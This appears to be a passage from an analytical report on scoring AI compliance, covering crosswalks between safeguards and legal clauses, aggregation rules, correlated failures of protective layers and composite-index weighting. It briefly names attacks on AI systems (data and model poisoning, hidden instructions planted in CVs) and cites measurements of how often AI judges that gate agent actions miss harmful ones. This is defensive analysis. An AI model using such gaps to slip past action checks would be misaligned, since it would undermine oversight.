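Controls are linked much more loosely to risks than to laws. For each legal requirement, Eisenberg and colleagues try to find the smallest set of controls that satisfies it and the specific tasks it demands. For risks, they assume only that a linked control reduces the risk by a non-negligible amount, which depends on the circumstances. That is a sensible way to suggest controls to a firm, but the Unified Control Framework does not provide the evidence needed to score every link as equally strong. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) also objects that a control can be perfectly mapped and still go unenforced. Checking enforcement was outside the scope of the Unified Control Framework.

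Any crosswalk also needs updating. Eisenberg and colleagues tested theirs on Colorado's 2024 law, which, according to Dhiman, the state repealed and replaced in 2026. Butt and colleagues planned their adoption timetable around the August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems, which the EU has since postponed. Credo AI's *Enterprise AI Governance Platform* now advertises more than 110 controls, though the company does not say how they relate to the original 42.

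AspisAI is a smaller demonstration that covers general cybersecurity and privacy rules instead of AI frameworks. Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues encoded 26 requirements from four frameworks and ran 11 test cases on an imaginary energy company. The software gave the expected answer in all 11 and found all three gaps the team had put in the evidence. But the team also wrote the rules, the evidence and the expected answers, so the results mainly show that the software does what its makers intended.

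They recognised this problem and added two outside checks. Of seven links they compared with NIST's published references, four matched exactly. The other three led to different controls in the same family, which they did not count as errors. That may be fair if a user only needs a pointer to the right topic, but two controls in one family can protect against quite different things. They also ran the software on public security data about Prometheus, an open-source monitoring tool, and it flagged unsigned releases and unresolved vulnerabilities in the third-party code that Prometheus uses. In further tests, they found that the software accepts whatever a firm declares, with or without proof.

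### Agreement between mappers

If two competent people would map the same safeguards differently, the score depends partly on who made the crosswalk. One way to check is to have both map the same items and count how often they agree, though raw agreement can be high by chance. Suppose two mappers each judge 100 pairs of requirements and each mark about 85 as related. If they had assigned those marks at random, they would still agree on roughly 75 pairs, with both choosing "related" for about 72 and "unrelated" for about two.

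Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *p*ₒ as the observed agreement and *p*ₑ as the agreement expected by chance, it is

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

If the two mappers agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 75% by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4. This means they achieved only 40% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

Butt and colleagues have not yet measured agreement, but they plan to have two independent practitioners classify 30 obligations, with a target kappa of at least 0.70. They say they will revise the crosswalk if the classifications prove unstable. This would be an improvement, although with only 30 items, a kappa of 0.70 would be uncertain by roughly ±0.2. The practitioners will classify each obligation only by its subject, its type and the part of the transport system it applies to. They will not judge whether two obligations require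 the same action, which determines what gets merged.

A second reader with a copy of ISO/IEC 42001 could also catch simpler errors. Butt and colleagues state that Annex A of the standard has nine control areas, but their catalogue cites 12, with numbers as high as A.18, so some of the references must be wrong. Their software found no broken links because it checks only that every link leads to something in its own catalogue.

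High agreement does not prove that a mapping is right, since two people with the same training can make the same mistake. Broad clauses are also easy to agree about. Most engineers would quickly put both signature checks and adversarial training under "robustness and security", so kappa might be excellent. A high kappa would show that people can apply the category consistently, but not that the safeguards in it protect against the same risk.

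### Linking each safeguard to a risk

A crosswalk between safeguards and clauses is therefore not enough for anyone who wants to learn about risk, however well it is made. The crosswalk for Article 15(5) might contain these four rows:

| Safeguard | Relation to Article 15(5) | Risk route |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of training data | Supports (one example) | Data poisoning |
| Signature checks on downloaded models | Supports (one example) | Model poisoning |
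| Adversarial training | Supports (one example) | Adversarial examples |
| Differential privacy | Supports (one example) | Confidentiality attacks |

The last column lets readers see which routes a firm has left open. Without it, the four safeguards look interchangeable. Firm A, which vets its training data but ignores manipulated inputs, would have one supporting safeguard, and so would Firm B, which does the opposite.

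Some safeguards don't fit neatly into such a column. An incident response plan, for example, helps with nearly every risk, so assigning it to just one would be artificial. Eisenberg and colleagues solve this problem by allowing each control to have several risks and each risk several controls, but this creates more work, since 42 controls and 50 scenarios make 2,100 possible pairs. Scarfone and colleagues advise recording only the strongest direct relationships. That seems a reasonable compromise for a score, as long as every serious risk still gets a row even when no safeguard addresses it.

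Many AI frameworks already link safeguards to risks. In a 2025 review, Saeri and colleagues collected 831 safeguards, or "mitigations", from 13 documents by governments, standards bodies and researchers. Seven of the documents link safeguards to risks explicitly, two do so implicitly and four do not. The seven contain 539 of the safeguards, or about 65%, so these links often exist before anyone starts a crosswalk.

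Sorting safeguards by type can obscure which risks they address. Saeri and colleagues sorted 831 safeguards into four categories and 23 subcategories, mostly by the kind of action involved. They also tried grouping by risk, but other groupings accommodated more of the safeguards. Sixteen still fitted nowhere. Their taxonomy is useful for finding out what kinds of safeguard exist, but a subcategory such as "Testing & Auditing" mixes tests for very different dangers. They also found that authors use terms like "red teaming", which generally means attacking one's own system to find weaknesses, for different activities carried out by different people, so a mapper who matches safeguards by name could easily be misled.

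Companies seldom publish the link between safeguards and risks. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT FutureTech, examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the 100 largest, 71 reported at least one measure to reduce AI risks. The researchers planned to match each measure to the risk it addressed, but dropped the plan because companies so rarely gave enough detail. Only 68 of the 100 acknowledged any specific AI risk, so at least three reported a safeguard without naming any risk it might address.

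The study covers only what companies make public, and it leaves out leading AI developers whose shares were not publicly traded, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies' internal files may well be better, but outsiders who score companies have to work from public documents. If a company says only that it "tests its AI systems for safety", a scorer can mark a testing clause as met but cannot tell whether the tests related to the company's main risks.

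Reporting rules could fix much of this by including a question about which risk each safeguard addresses. The Hiroshima AI Process, which began among the G7 countries, has a voluntary reporting framework for organisations that develop or deploy AI. In its first round, 24 organisations reported, and reviewers found the answers hard to compare or verify. Version 2.0, from May 2026, replaced open questions with structured ones and has separate questions for model developers, application providers and deployers. But according to Saeri and colleagues, it still has no questions about which AI risks an organisation is exposed to or which mitigation addresses which risk.

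ISO/IEC 42001 already requires organisations that follow it to list every control and justify in writing why they included or excluded it. A firm could also state in each justification which risk the control is meant to reduce. A scorer could then check whether the firm's main risks appear on the list.

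## Scoring one clause that covers several safeguards

When a crosswalk lists several safeguards under one clause, the builders of a score need a rule for turning them into a single mark. Four simple rules cover most of the options:

| Rule | Calculation | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Any one suffices | Full marks if the firm has at least one of the safeguards (the maximum) | Each safeguard could do the whole job alone |
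| Share in place | Safeguards the firm has, divided by safeguards listed (the average) | Every safeguard removes the same amount of risk, whatever else the firm has |
| Weakest one | The mark of the worst safeguard, so zero if any is missing (the minimum) | One gap is enough to undo the rest |
| Weighted points | Points earned, divided by points available | Each safeguard removes its own separate amount of risk, in proportion to its points |

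Economists know three of these from the study of shared goods. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that a shared good can depend on the smallest or largest individual contribution instead of the sum. If neighbours each build a stretch of a flood wall, the lowest stretch determines how well it protects them all, whereas a cure for a disease needs only one successful laboratory. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the same distinction to system reliability, which can depend on people's total effort, the least effort or the greatest.

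The weakest-one rule is already law for some American defence contractors. eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, part of the US government's online regulations, breaks each cybersecurity requirement into objectives. If a contractor fails one applicable objective, the assessor marks the whole requirement "not met". At the programme's middle level, the contractor then loses one, three or five points, depending on how much damage the gap could do. It therefore loses the same number of points whether it fails one of the requirement's objectives or all of them.

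The regulation allows partial credit for only two requirements. A contractor without multi-factor login loses five points, but one that has it for remote and privileged users loses only three, because those users are fewer and more critical. Similarly, a contractor loses five points for having no encryption but only three if its encryption lacks the required government validation. In both cases a partial safeguard gives some protection, and the drafters evidently thought this was rarely true of the other requirements.

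Every rule also needs a way to handle safeguards that do not apply. Under the American regulation, "not applicable" counts as met. Article 15(5) requires its measures only "where appropriate", so a scorer needs a similar option there. But that option can easily hide a serious gap. A firm with no protection against confidentiality attacks can score 100% under all four rules if it persuades its assessor that none is needed.

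### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two AI systems, X and Y, were trained on medical records and face identical attacks. The invented figures below show each system's expected yearly losses in thousands of euros. Each safeguard removes 90% of the loss from the risk it addresses and does not affect losses from other risks.

| Risk route | Safeguard | Loss without it | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
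| Data poisoning | Screening of training data | 10 | 1 |
| Model poisoning | Signature checks on components | 10 | 1 |
| Manipulated inputs | Adversarial training | 20 | 2 |
| Confidentiality attacks | Differential privacy | 160 | 16 |

System X lacks only the confidentiality protection, so its residual loss is 1 + 1 + 2 + 160 = 164. System Y lacks only the screening of training data, which leaves 10 + 1 + 2 + 16 = 29. The four rules give these scores:

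| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Any one suffices | 100% | 100% |
| Share in place | 75% | 75% |
| Weakest one | 0% | 0% |
| Points weighted by loss | 20% | 95% |
| **Residual loss** | **164** | **29** |

Three of the rules give X and Y equal scores, even though X's expected losses are more than five times Y's. The weakest-one rule is no better than the others here, although it looks the most cautious.

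A more sophisticated formula would still give X and Y the same score if it treated the safeguards as interchangeable. Using 1 for a safeguard that a system has and 0 for one it lacks, we can write X as (1, 1, 1, 0) and Y as (0, 1, 1, 1), in the order of the table. A scoring rule *f* treats the safeguards as interchangeable if swapping any two marks never changes the score. Swapping the first and last marks of X produces Y, so *f*(X) = *f*(Y).

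The proof assumes only that the rule ignores which safeguard is which, and it assumes nothing about the losses. It therefore covers medians, geometric means, pass marks such as "at least three out of four" and any other formula with that property. It also holds for finer grades. If assessors grade each safeguard from 0 to 3, the same swap turns (3, 3, 3, 0) into (0, 3, 3, 3) without changing the score.

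It is also possible to work out how much difference such a rule can hide. With yes-or-no marks, the score can depend only on the number of safeguards in place, *k*. If each safeguard removes a share *r* of the loss on its own route, the widest possible gap between two systems with the same score is

*r* × (sum of the *k* largest losses − sum of the *k* smallest losses)

For *k* = 3 this is 0.9 × (190 − 40) = 135, which is the gap between X and Y. For *k* = 2 it is 144, since a system with two safeguards could have a residual loss as low as 38 or as high as 182. The gap is zero if a system has all the safeguards or none, or if the routes are equally dangerous. If each route had carried a loss of 50, X and Y would both have had a residual loss of 65, and the share of safeguards in place would have been a good score.

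Unequal losses can also put systems in the wrong order. A third system with only confidentiality protection would score 25% by share, compared with 75% for X, but its residual loss would be 10 + 10 + 20 + 16 = 56, about a third of X's.

Weighting by loss solves the problem in this example because it gives the safeguards different weights. X has covered routes that account for 40 of the total loss of 200, or 20%, and Y has covered 190, or 95%. Residual loss is then 200 − 180 × score.

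That result depends on every safeguard being equally effective. If they differ, each safeguard should be weighted by the loss it removes, not the loss on its route. Suppose differential privacy stopped only half of the confidentiality losses. The four weights would be 9, 9, 18 and 80, and Y would score 92%. But a system with all four safeguards would score 100% and still have a residual loss of 84. The weighted score measures how much of the available protection a firm has in place, not how exposed the firm is, so it makes sense to report the residual loss as well, though the loss estimates behind it may be poor.

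### Matching the rule to how the safeguards work

The right rule depends on how the safeguards reduce harm, and the safeguards under one clause may do so in several ways.

Losses from separate attack routes add up. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety measures for AI agents, describes these measures as complements, not substitutes. For example, checks on an agent's actions cannot fully neutralise a poisoning attack on the information it takes in. Article 15(5) as a whole should therefore not be scored as met when only one safeguard is in place. Nor should its score be the unweighted share of safeguards in place, unless the routes carry similar losses.

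*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the probability that an attack gets past successive independent layers on the same route as the product of their miss rates. Suppose a hiring firm filters hidden instructions out of CVs and the filter misses 10% of them. If the ranking model then follows 10% of those that get through, only 1% of the attempts succeed.

When safeguards are substitutes for one another, the clause takes the highest of their scores. For example, a firm that trains its own model from scratch has no downloaded model to check, so adding a signature checker would give it no extra protection and should not raise its score.

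Some safeguards work only in combination. If monitoring detects 90% of attacks but staff respond in time to only half of the alerts, the two together stop 45%. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR-CAM Standard Artifact (V1.0)*, a model for analysing risk controls, similarly describes controls as interdependent functions that act as a system. A checklist that gives one point for monitoring and another for a response plan would give half marks for monitoring without any response, which stops no attacks.

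For a clause with several routes and independent layers on each, these pieces fit into one formula:

*R* = Σᵢ *L*ᵢ × Πⱼ *m*ᵢⱼ

Here *R* is the residual loss, *L*ᵢ is the loss on route *i* without safeguards, and *m*ᵢⱼ is the share of that loss layer *j* lets through. A group of substitutes counts as one layer with the lowest *m* in the group. Monitoring and response together count as one layer with *m* = 0.55.

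The formula shows why counting safeguards is a poor guide to what a firm should do next. Adding a second, independent 90% layer against manipulated inputs would raise Y's count by one and lower its residual loss from 29 to 27.2. Starting to screen its training data would also raise the count by one, but would lower the loss to 20.

The weakest-one rule is easier to justify when attackers can choose between routes. An applicant who wants a higher rank can use either a doctored CV or poisoned training data, so closing one route will send some attackers to the other. The losses from each route are therefore not fixed and can't simply be added. But someone after private medical records gains nothing from a higher rank. A sensible compromise might be to score routes that serve the same goal by the weakest one, and add up the losses across different goals.

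### Layers that fail together

The multiplication is right only if the layers fail independently. If the filter and the ranking model both miss 10% of doctored CVs and they are the same 10%, then 10% get through and the second layer is worthless. Between these extremes, for two layers that each miss a share *p*, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *φp*(1 − *p*)

where *φ* is the correlation between their failures. With *p* = 0.1, out of 1,000 attempts, 10 succeed if *φ* is 0, 55 if it is 0.5 and 100 if it is 1.

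Correlation between failures matters more as the number of safeguards grows. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten. Dung and Mai conclude that a less reliable technique can be worth more than a more reliable one if it fails in different circumstances from the rest. A rule that scores each safeguard separately cannot reflect this.

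Having different makers does not guarantee that safeguards will fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a classic experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. People with similar training made similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. The same happens with AI-written code. When Nogueira and colleagues combined programs from five models by majority vote, reliability improved by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

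Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action fail together. On 560 actions that the checks should have blocked, two AI judges each missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with about 1.1% if their errors had been independent. When an AI judge was paired with a set of fixed rules, which missed 13.4% on their own, both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

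Yang's results support mixing different kinds of safeguard, within limits. Yang found no sign that the rules and the AI judges failed together but could not establish that they were independent, and the test did not include attackers who adapt to the checks. The rules also missed 53% of a set of actions they were not designed for, and a layer that weak lets a lot through even if it is independent. Adding rules reduced the rule set's misses by 20% but caught nothing that a group of three AI judges had let through. A score based on how well each layer performs alone would have risen, even though the two layers together caught nothing more.

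Adding judges of the same kind also provides less evidence than adding independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, so together they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for correlated measurements gives the same result: 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

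Industrial safety engineers have struggled with this for longer. After the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, operators of similar sites analysed the risk of overfilling their tanks. They estimated how often something would start an overfill, then multiplied that by the chance that each layer of protection would fail. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of these analyses for the British safety regulator. Many did not show that the layers were independent, and often two layers seemed to rely on the same level sensor or controller.

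One company listed failure of the automatic tank gauge as a possible cause of an overfill, but also counted the gauge's alarms as protection against overfills. It put the chances of failure at 0.4 for a manual shutdown, 0.3 for the alarms and 0.42 for an automatic valve, which multiply to about a 5% chance that all three fail. But when the gauge has failed, its alarms fail too, so the chance is at least 0.4 × 0.42, or about 17%. Chambers and colleagues judged the companies' documents without inspecting the sites, so they may have misread some details. It is also easy to count dependent safeguards as separate ones in a compliance file. For example, a firm could list an input filter and an output filter as two safeguards when both call the same language model.

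Few scorers will have enough data to estimate *φ*. They can at least check what each pair of layers shares, such as a model, a supplier, a data source or a person who has to respond, and not multiply when the layers share something important.

### Points by type of action in Microsoft's Compliance Manager

Microsoft's Compliance Manager uses weighted points, and the weights depend on the type of action. A "mandatory" action is one that users cannot bypass, such as a centrally enforced password policy, while a "discretionary" one relies on people to follow a rule. Preventative actions address specific risks, detective actions look for signs of trouble, and corrective actions limit the damage afterwards. Microsoft assigns these values:

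| | Mandatory | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|
| Preventative | 27 | 9 |
| Detective | 3 | 1 |
| Corrective | 3 | 1 |

Microsoft says that the point values reflect the risk each action represents and that the score can help firms set priorities. If the points are proportional to the risk an action removes, a mandatory action removes three times as much risk as a discretionary one, and a preventative action removes nine times as much as a detective or corrective one. One mandatory preventative action earns as many points as 27 discretionary detective ones.

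The ranking is reasonable, since stopping an attack is usually better than detecting it, and people do forget to follow rules. The fixed ratios are much harder to defend. Attackers can make poisoned training examples look ordinary, so screening may miss many of them, and a good test of the finished model might well prevent more harm. Article 15(5) also covers detection and response, yet if a firm needs one mandatory action of each type, prevention alone earns 27 of the 33 points, or 82%.

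The larger problem is that the point values do not depend on how much is at stake on each route. If all four safeguards in the invented example counted as preventative and mandatory, each would earn 27 points, and systems X and Y would again both score 75%. If differential privacy instead counted as discretionary, because engineers have to switch it on for each training run, it would be worth 9 points out of a total of 90. X, which lacks it, would score 90%, and Y, which lacks the screening, would score 70%. As long as Y's engineers remember to switch it on, the residual losses are still 164 for X and 29 for Y, so the system with the larger loss would get the higher score.

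How the tool counts actions can change the weights further. In Microsoft's example, a company has a technical action and a non-technical action, each worth three points and each appearing in five groups. The technical action earns three points in total because the company only needs to do it once. The non-technical action, such as a document or procedure, earns 15 because the company has to do it in every group. By the same logic, a voluntary preventative procedure worth 9 points would earn 45 across five groups, more than the 27 for an unavoidable technical safeguard.

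That is a fair way to count work, and Microsoft describes the score as a measure of progress through recommended actions. It also warns that the recommendations do not guarantee compliance and that customers must evaluate the effectiveness of their controls themselves. The ratios mislead mainly when someone treats them as estimates of risk.

### How much the choice of rule matters in practice

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) changed only the rule for combining scores. They built their scoring system on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems and of mitigations against them. They graded 15 controls from 0 to 3 in five open-source AI projects, using only public files such as lists of software versions and security policies. They then combined the control grades into mitigation scores, and those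 scores into a rating from 0 to 3 of how feasible each of 54 attack techniques would be.

Their basic rule divides the controls for a mitigation into mandatory ones, which are all necessary, and compensating ones, which can replace each other. The strength of the mitigation is

min(lowest mandatory grade, highest compensating grade)

Suppose a mitigation has two mandatory controls graded 3 and 2, and two compensating controls graded 0 and 3. Its strength is min(2, 3) = 2. Huang and colleagues compared this method with a strict variant that takes the lowest of all the grades (0 here) and a permissive variant that takes the highest (3 here).

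The study gave each project an index, which is the sum of its feasibility ratings multiplied by a constant 2 for impact. The worst possible value is therefore 54 × 3 × 2 = 324. To see how the variants respond to improvements, the study raised up to eight controls in every project to the top grade on paper and recalculated the index.

| Variant | Index before the improvements | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
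| Basic | 198 to 324 | 7% to 18% |
| Strict | 324 for every project | 0% |
| Permissive | 192 to 324 | 10% to 23% |

The strict variant was useless for these projects because each was missing enough controls to give every technique the worst rating. Raising the grades of eight controls changed none of the ratings, since other controls stayed at zero. Threat modelling, for example, had a grade of 0 in all five projects and was not one of the eight. The zeros are partly due to Huang and colleagues giving that grade to any control they could not find evidence of in public files, so the projects' real defences may be better.

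The choice between the basic and permissive variants mattered less. It changed the size of the improvements but didn't change the order of the five projects, either before or after those improvements. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who has to choose a rule without much evidence. But the experiment changed only how controls combine into mitigations. In all three variants, a technique got the worst rating if any of its core mitigations was absent, and a more lenient rule at that step might have made a larger difference.

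A falling index can also hide unchanged weak points. In KServe, a tool for running AI models, the improvements lowered the index from 198 to 184 under the basic rule, but 19 techniques had the worst feasibility rating before and after.

Huang and colleagues recommend trying a rule on a few representative projects first. If more than about 90% of techniques get the worst rating in most of those projects, the rule is too strict to be informative. A rule that gives nearly every technique the best rating is too lenient.

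Rules based on a minimum are also sensitive to disagreement between assessors. When a second assessor graded two of the projects, the two assessors gave the same grade in 60% of 30 cases and were within one grade in 97%. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that differences between assessors are unlikely to dominate the results. But in 7 of the 12 disagreements, only one assessor gave a zero. A difference between 0 and 1 hardly changes an average, but under a minimum rule it can decide whether a mitigation counts as absent and so whether an attack gets the worst rating.

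### Equal ratings for very unequal risks

Coarse grades also cause problems, and the best-known criticism of them concerns risk matrices, which are tables that combine a rating for how often something happens with a rating for how bad it is to give a priority level. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed them mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Risks of very different sizes can get the same rating, which Cox calls "range compression".

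A matrix can also give the smaller risk the higher rating. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, which applies an American military standard to two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest rating for frequency, but an ounce counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated a medium risk and the second a high risk. But the first leak spills 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, which is more than five times as much fuel as the second.

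Cox's harshest finding is that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that its users would do better to choose at random, when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. For example, a simple matrix might call a probability low if it is under 50% and a loss low if it is under 50 on a scale of 100. A hazard with a 40% chance of a loss of 35 is low on both and gets the lowest rating, although its expected loss is 14. A hazard with a 10% chance of a loss of 65 gets a higher rating, although its expected loss is only 6.5. If the probability (in per cent) and the loss always add up to 75, as they do for these two, every hazard with the higher rating has a smaller expected loss than every hazard with the lowest rating.

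Unlike a risk matrix, a clause score usually grades safeguards and leaves out frequency and severity. But it compresses risks in much the same way, and Cox's warning that risk-matrix categories cannot guide the allocation of resources applies to it too. If a company owned both of the invented systems and could afford one more safeguard this year, it would see a score of 75% for each and could raise either to 100%. Fixing system X would save 144 a year, and fixing system Y would save 9.

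## Combining clause scores into a single figure

A framework usually has dozens of clauses, so a score of 75% on one clause is only part of the total score. The total is a composite indicator, which combines several indicators with no natural common unit into a single figure. International organisations have built composite indicators of countries' competitiveness, innovation and sustainability for decades, and they have already made most of the mistakes that someone building a compliance score could make.

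The usual manual for combining scores into a single figure is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It starts with defining the concept and choosing the indicators, which for a compliance score means choosing a construct, mapping safeguards and scoring clauses. The builder then normalises, weights and aggregates the scores, and tests how robust the result is.

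### Normalising and aggregating

Normalising means putting the scores on a common scale. An assessor may have marked one clause yes or no, another from 0 to 3 and another as a percentage. With fixed endpoints, the grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 33, 67 and 100, which assumes that every step up is worth the same. A common alternative, min-max normalisation, takes its endpoints from the lowest and highest scores in the group:

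normalised score = 100 × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Min-max normalisation rescales firms' scores on a clause so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 100. If the scores run from 80% to 100%, a firm with 85% gets a normalised score of 25. If a new firm then scores 0%, the first firm's normalised score rises to 85, although it has changed nothing. Fixed endpoints are usually better for a compliance score because firms want to see whether they have improved.

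Aggregation turns the normalised scores into one number. Suppose Firm C scores 60 on each of data governance, human oversight and cybersecurity, and Firm D scores 100, 70 and 10 on the same three.

| Rule | Formula for *n* clauses | Firm C | Firm D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n* | 60 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ)^(1/*n*) | 60 | 41 |
| Minimum | the smallest *x*ᵢ | 60 | 10 |

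These versions weight all clauses equally. With unequal weights that add up to 1, the arithmetic mean multiplies each score by its weight, and the geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight.

Some means favour uneven scores. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) describes a statistical score, proposed by Giudici and Kolesnikov, that combines an AI model's accuracy, explainability and robustness. Users can choose the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean or the quadratic mean, which is the square root of the average square. The quadratic mean would give Firm C 60 and Firm D 71, ranking the firm with almost no cybersecurity higher.

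### When strength in one clause can offset weakness in another

Compensability is how far a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. The arithmetic mean allows full compensation, so Firm D's 40 extra points on data governance and 10 on human oversight cancel the 50 it lacks on cybersecurity. The geometric mean allows some compensation, and the minimum allows none.

Full compensation is defensible when the components measure the same kind of thing and their amounts can be added together. Expected losses in euros are the clearest case, because a euro saved on one risk offsets a euro lost on another. Full compensation is much harder to defend for legal adherence or for harms to different people. A provider of a high-risk system must meet every requirement that applies to it, so perfect data governance is no defence against a charge of poor human oversight. Similarly,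 a firm's excellent record-keeping does not benefit an applicant whose medical details leak from its hiring model.

The choice of rule also affects what firms improve next. Under the arithmetic mean, Firm D gains 3.3 points from a ten-point improvement on any clause, so it will probably pick the cheapest. Under the geometric mean, raising cybersecurity from 10 to 20 lifts its overall score from 41 to 52, whereas raising human oversight from 70 to 80 lifts it only to 43. The OECD handbook cites this incentive to improve weak areas as a reason to prefer the geometric mean.

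A single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI models, replaces zeros with one billionth to avoid a software error. But with three equally weighted components scored from 0 to 1, a firm with two perfect scores and a zero would still get only 0.001. The index also reports the arithmetic and geometric means together, which is more useful. A large gap between them, such as Firm D's 60 and 41, is a sign that strong components are hiding a weak one.

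### Weights are rates of exchange

Builders often set weights by asking which clauses matter most. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, show that this is a mistake if they then add up the weighted scores. The proof is short. Suppose the total is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … and the score on clause *j* falls by one point. The total falls by *w*ⱼ. To restore it, the score on another clause *r* must rise by an amount *S* for which *w*ᵣ*S* = *w*ⱼ, so

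*S* = *w*ⱼ / *w*ᵣ

In a weighted average, the weights determine how many points on one clause offset the loss of a point on another. If cybersecurity has a weight of 0.3 and documentation 0.1, a firm can offset a 20-point drop in its cybersecurity score by raising its documentation score 60 points. An expert who said that cybersecurity was "three times as important" may not have meant to approve that trade-off.

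Exchange rates also depend on the units of measurement, while importance does not. Munda and Nardo imagine a sustainability index in which a one-point fall in the percentage of protected species offsets 100 million euros of national income. If income is measured per head instead, the same trade-off needs a different weight, even though protecting species is no more or less important than before. Normalising the scores doesn't remove the problem. If scores on one clause run from 80 to 100 and those on another from 0 to 100, min-max normalisation makes one raw point on the first clause worth five on the second, even with equal weights.

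According to Munda and Nardo, the only consistent way to set weights for a sum is to ask about trade-offs directly. Suppose experts agree that a firm with 50 on cybersecurity and 80 on documentation is as safe as one with 60 and 30, other things being equal. Ten points of cybersecurity are then worth 50 of documentation, so cybersecurity should have five times the weight. Setting weights for *n* clauses requires *n* − 1 such comparisons. These are hard to make, and they are meaningful only if the scores are precise enough. If estimates exist of the loss that each point prevents, they would give the same ratios.

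Most people who build composite scores weight every component equally, ask experts to divide 100 points among the components, or set the weights with a statistical method. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) uses a statistical method to measure how capable AI models are under the AI Act. It weights benchmarks by principal component analysis, which looks for the combinations of scores along which models differ most. That is reasonable if a few underlying abilities drive most of the results. It would suit safeguards badly, because it gives less weight to any component that doesn't vary with the others, and a safeguard against a separate risk often won't.

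Builders who want weights to express importance can compare systems by a kind of vote instead. For each pair of systems, they add up the weights of the clauses on which each one does better, then choose the ranking that agrees best with these pairwise results. A high score on one clause can't make up for points lost on another, because the method ignores the size of a lead. For the same reason, a disastrous score counts the same as a narrow loss. Firm D beats Firm C on two of the three clauses, so with equal weights it would rank first despite its 10 for cybersecurity.

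### Stated weights and actual influence

A component's weight also fails to show how much it influences the ranking. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure influence by asking how much less the totals would vary, on average, if one component were the same for everyone. For a weighted sum of uncorrelated components, the influence of component *i* is

*S*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ²*σ*ᵢ² / (*w*₁²*σ*₁² + *w*₂²*σ*₂² + …)

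where *σ*ᵢ is the standard deviation of its scores, a measure of how widely they spread. Suppose a total gives half its weight to documentation and half to resistance to attacks. If firms' documentation scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and their resistance scores one of 20, documentation has an influence of 4 / (4 + 400), or about 1%.

Even when components have equal weights and the same spread, correlations between them can make their influence on the total unequal. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. Publications are uncorrelated with the other two, which correlate with each other at 0.7. Publications then have an influence of 0.23, while teaching and administrative work each have 0.66, almost three times as much. (Influences can add up to more than 1 when components are correlated.) A compliance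 total could favour paperwork in the same way if one diligent compliance officer writes the evidence for several clauses.

In real indices, a component's influence can differ greatly from its weight. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school and university enrolment had a third of the weight of income, but enrolment's influence was 81% and income's was 84%, because richer countries also tend to educate more of their people. The Sustainable Society Index gave equal weights to a country's use of resources and its contribution to a sustainable world. Holding resource use constant would have removed roughly two thirds of the variation in the totals, while holding the contribution to a sustainable world constant would have removed less than a tenth. Both components were negatively correlated with some of the others, so differences partly cancelled out.

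Changing the weights doesn't always give an index's components their intended relative influence. Paruolo and colleagues tried this on five indices, and four would have needed some negative weights. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) offers an algebraic method for making each component's share of the variance match its stated weight.

If every firm protects confidential data equally well, that protection should not affect the ranking, however important it is. A clause's low influence on the ranking is a warning mainly when the scores are close together because the assessment is too crude to tell firms apart, for example when every firm with a written policy gets 90%.

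### The number of clauses as a hidden weight

Weighting every clause equally can give risks unequal weights. The OECD handbook points out that weighting every indicator equally automatically gives more weight to dimensions with more indicators. Likewise, a risk split over five clauses counts five times as much as a risk confined to one.

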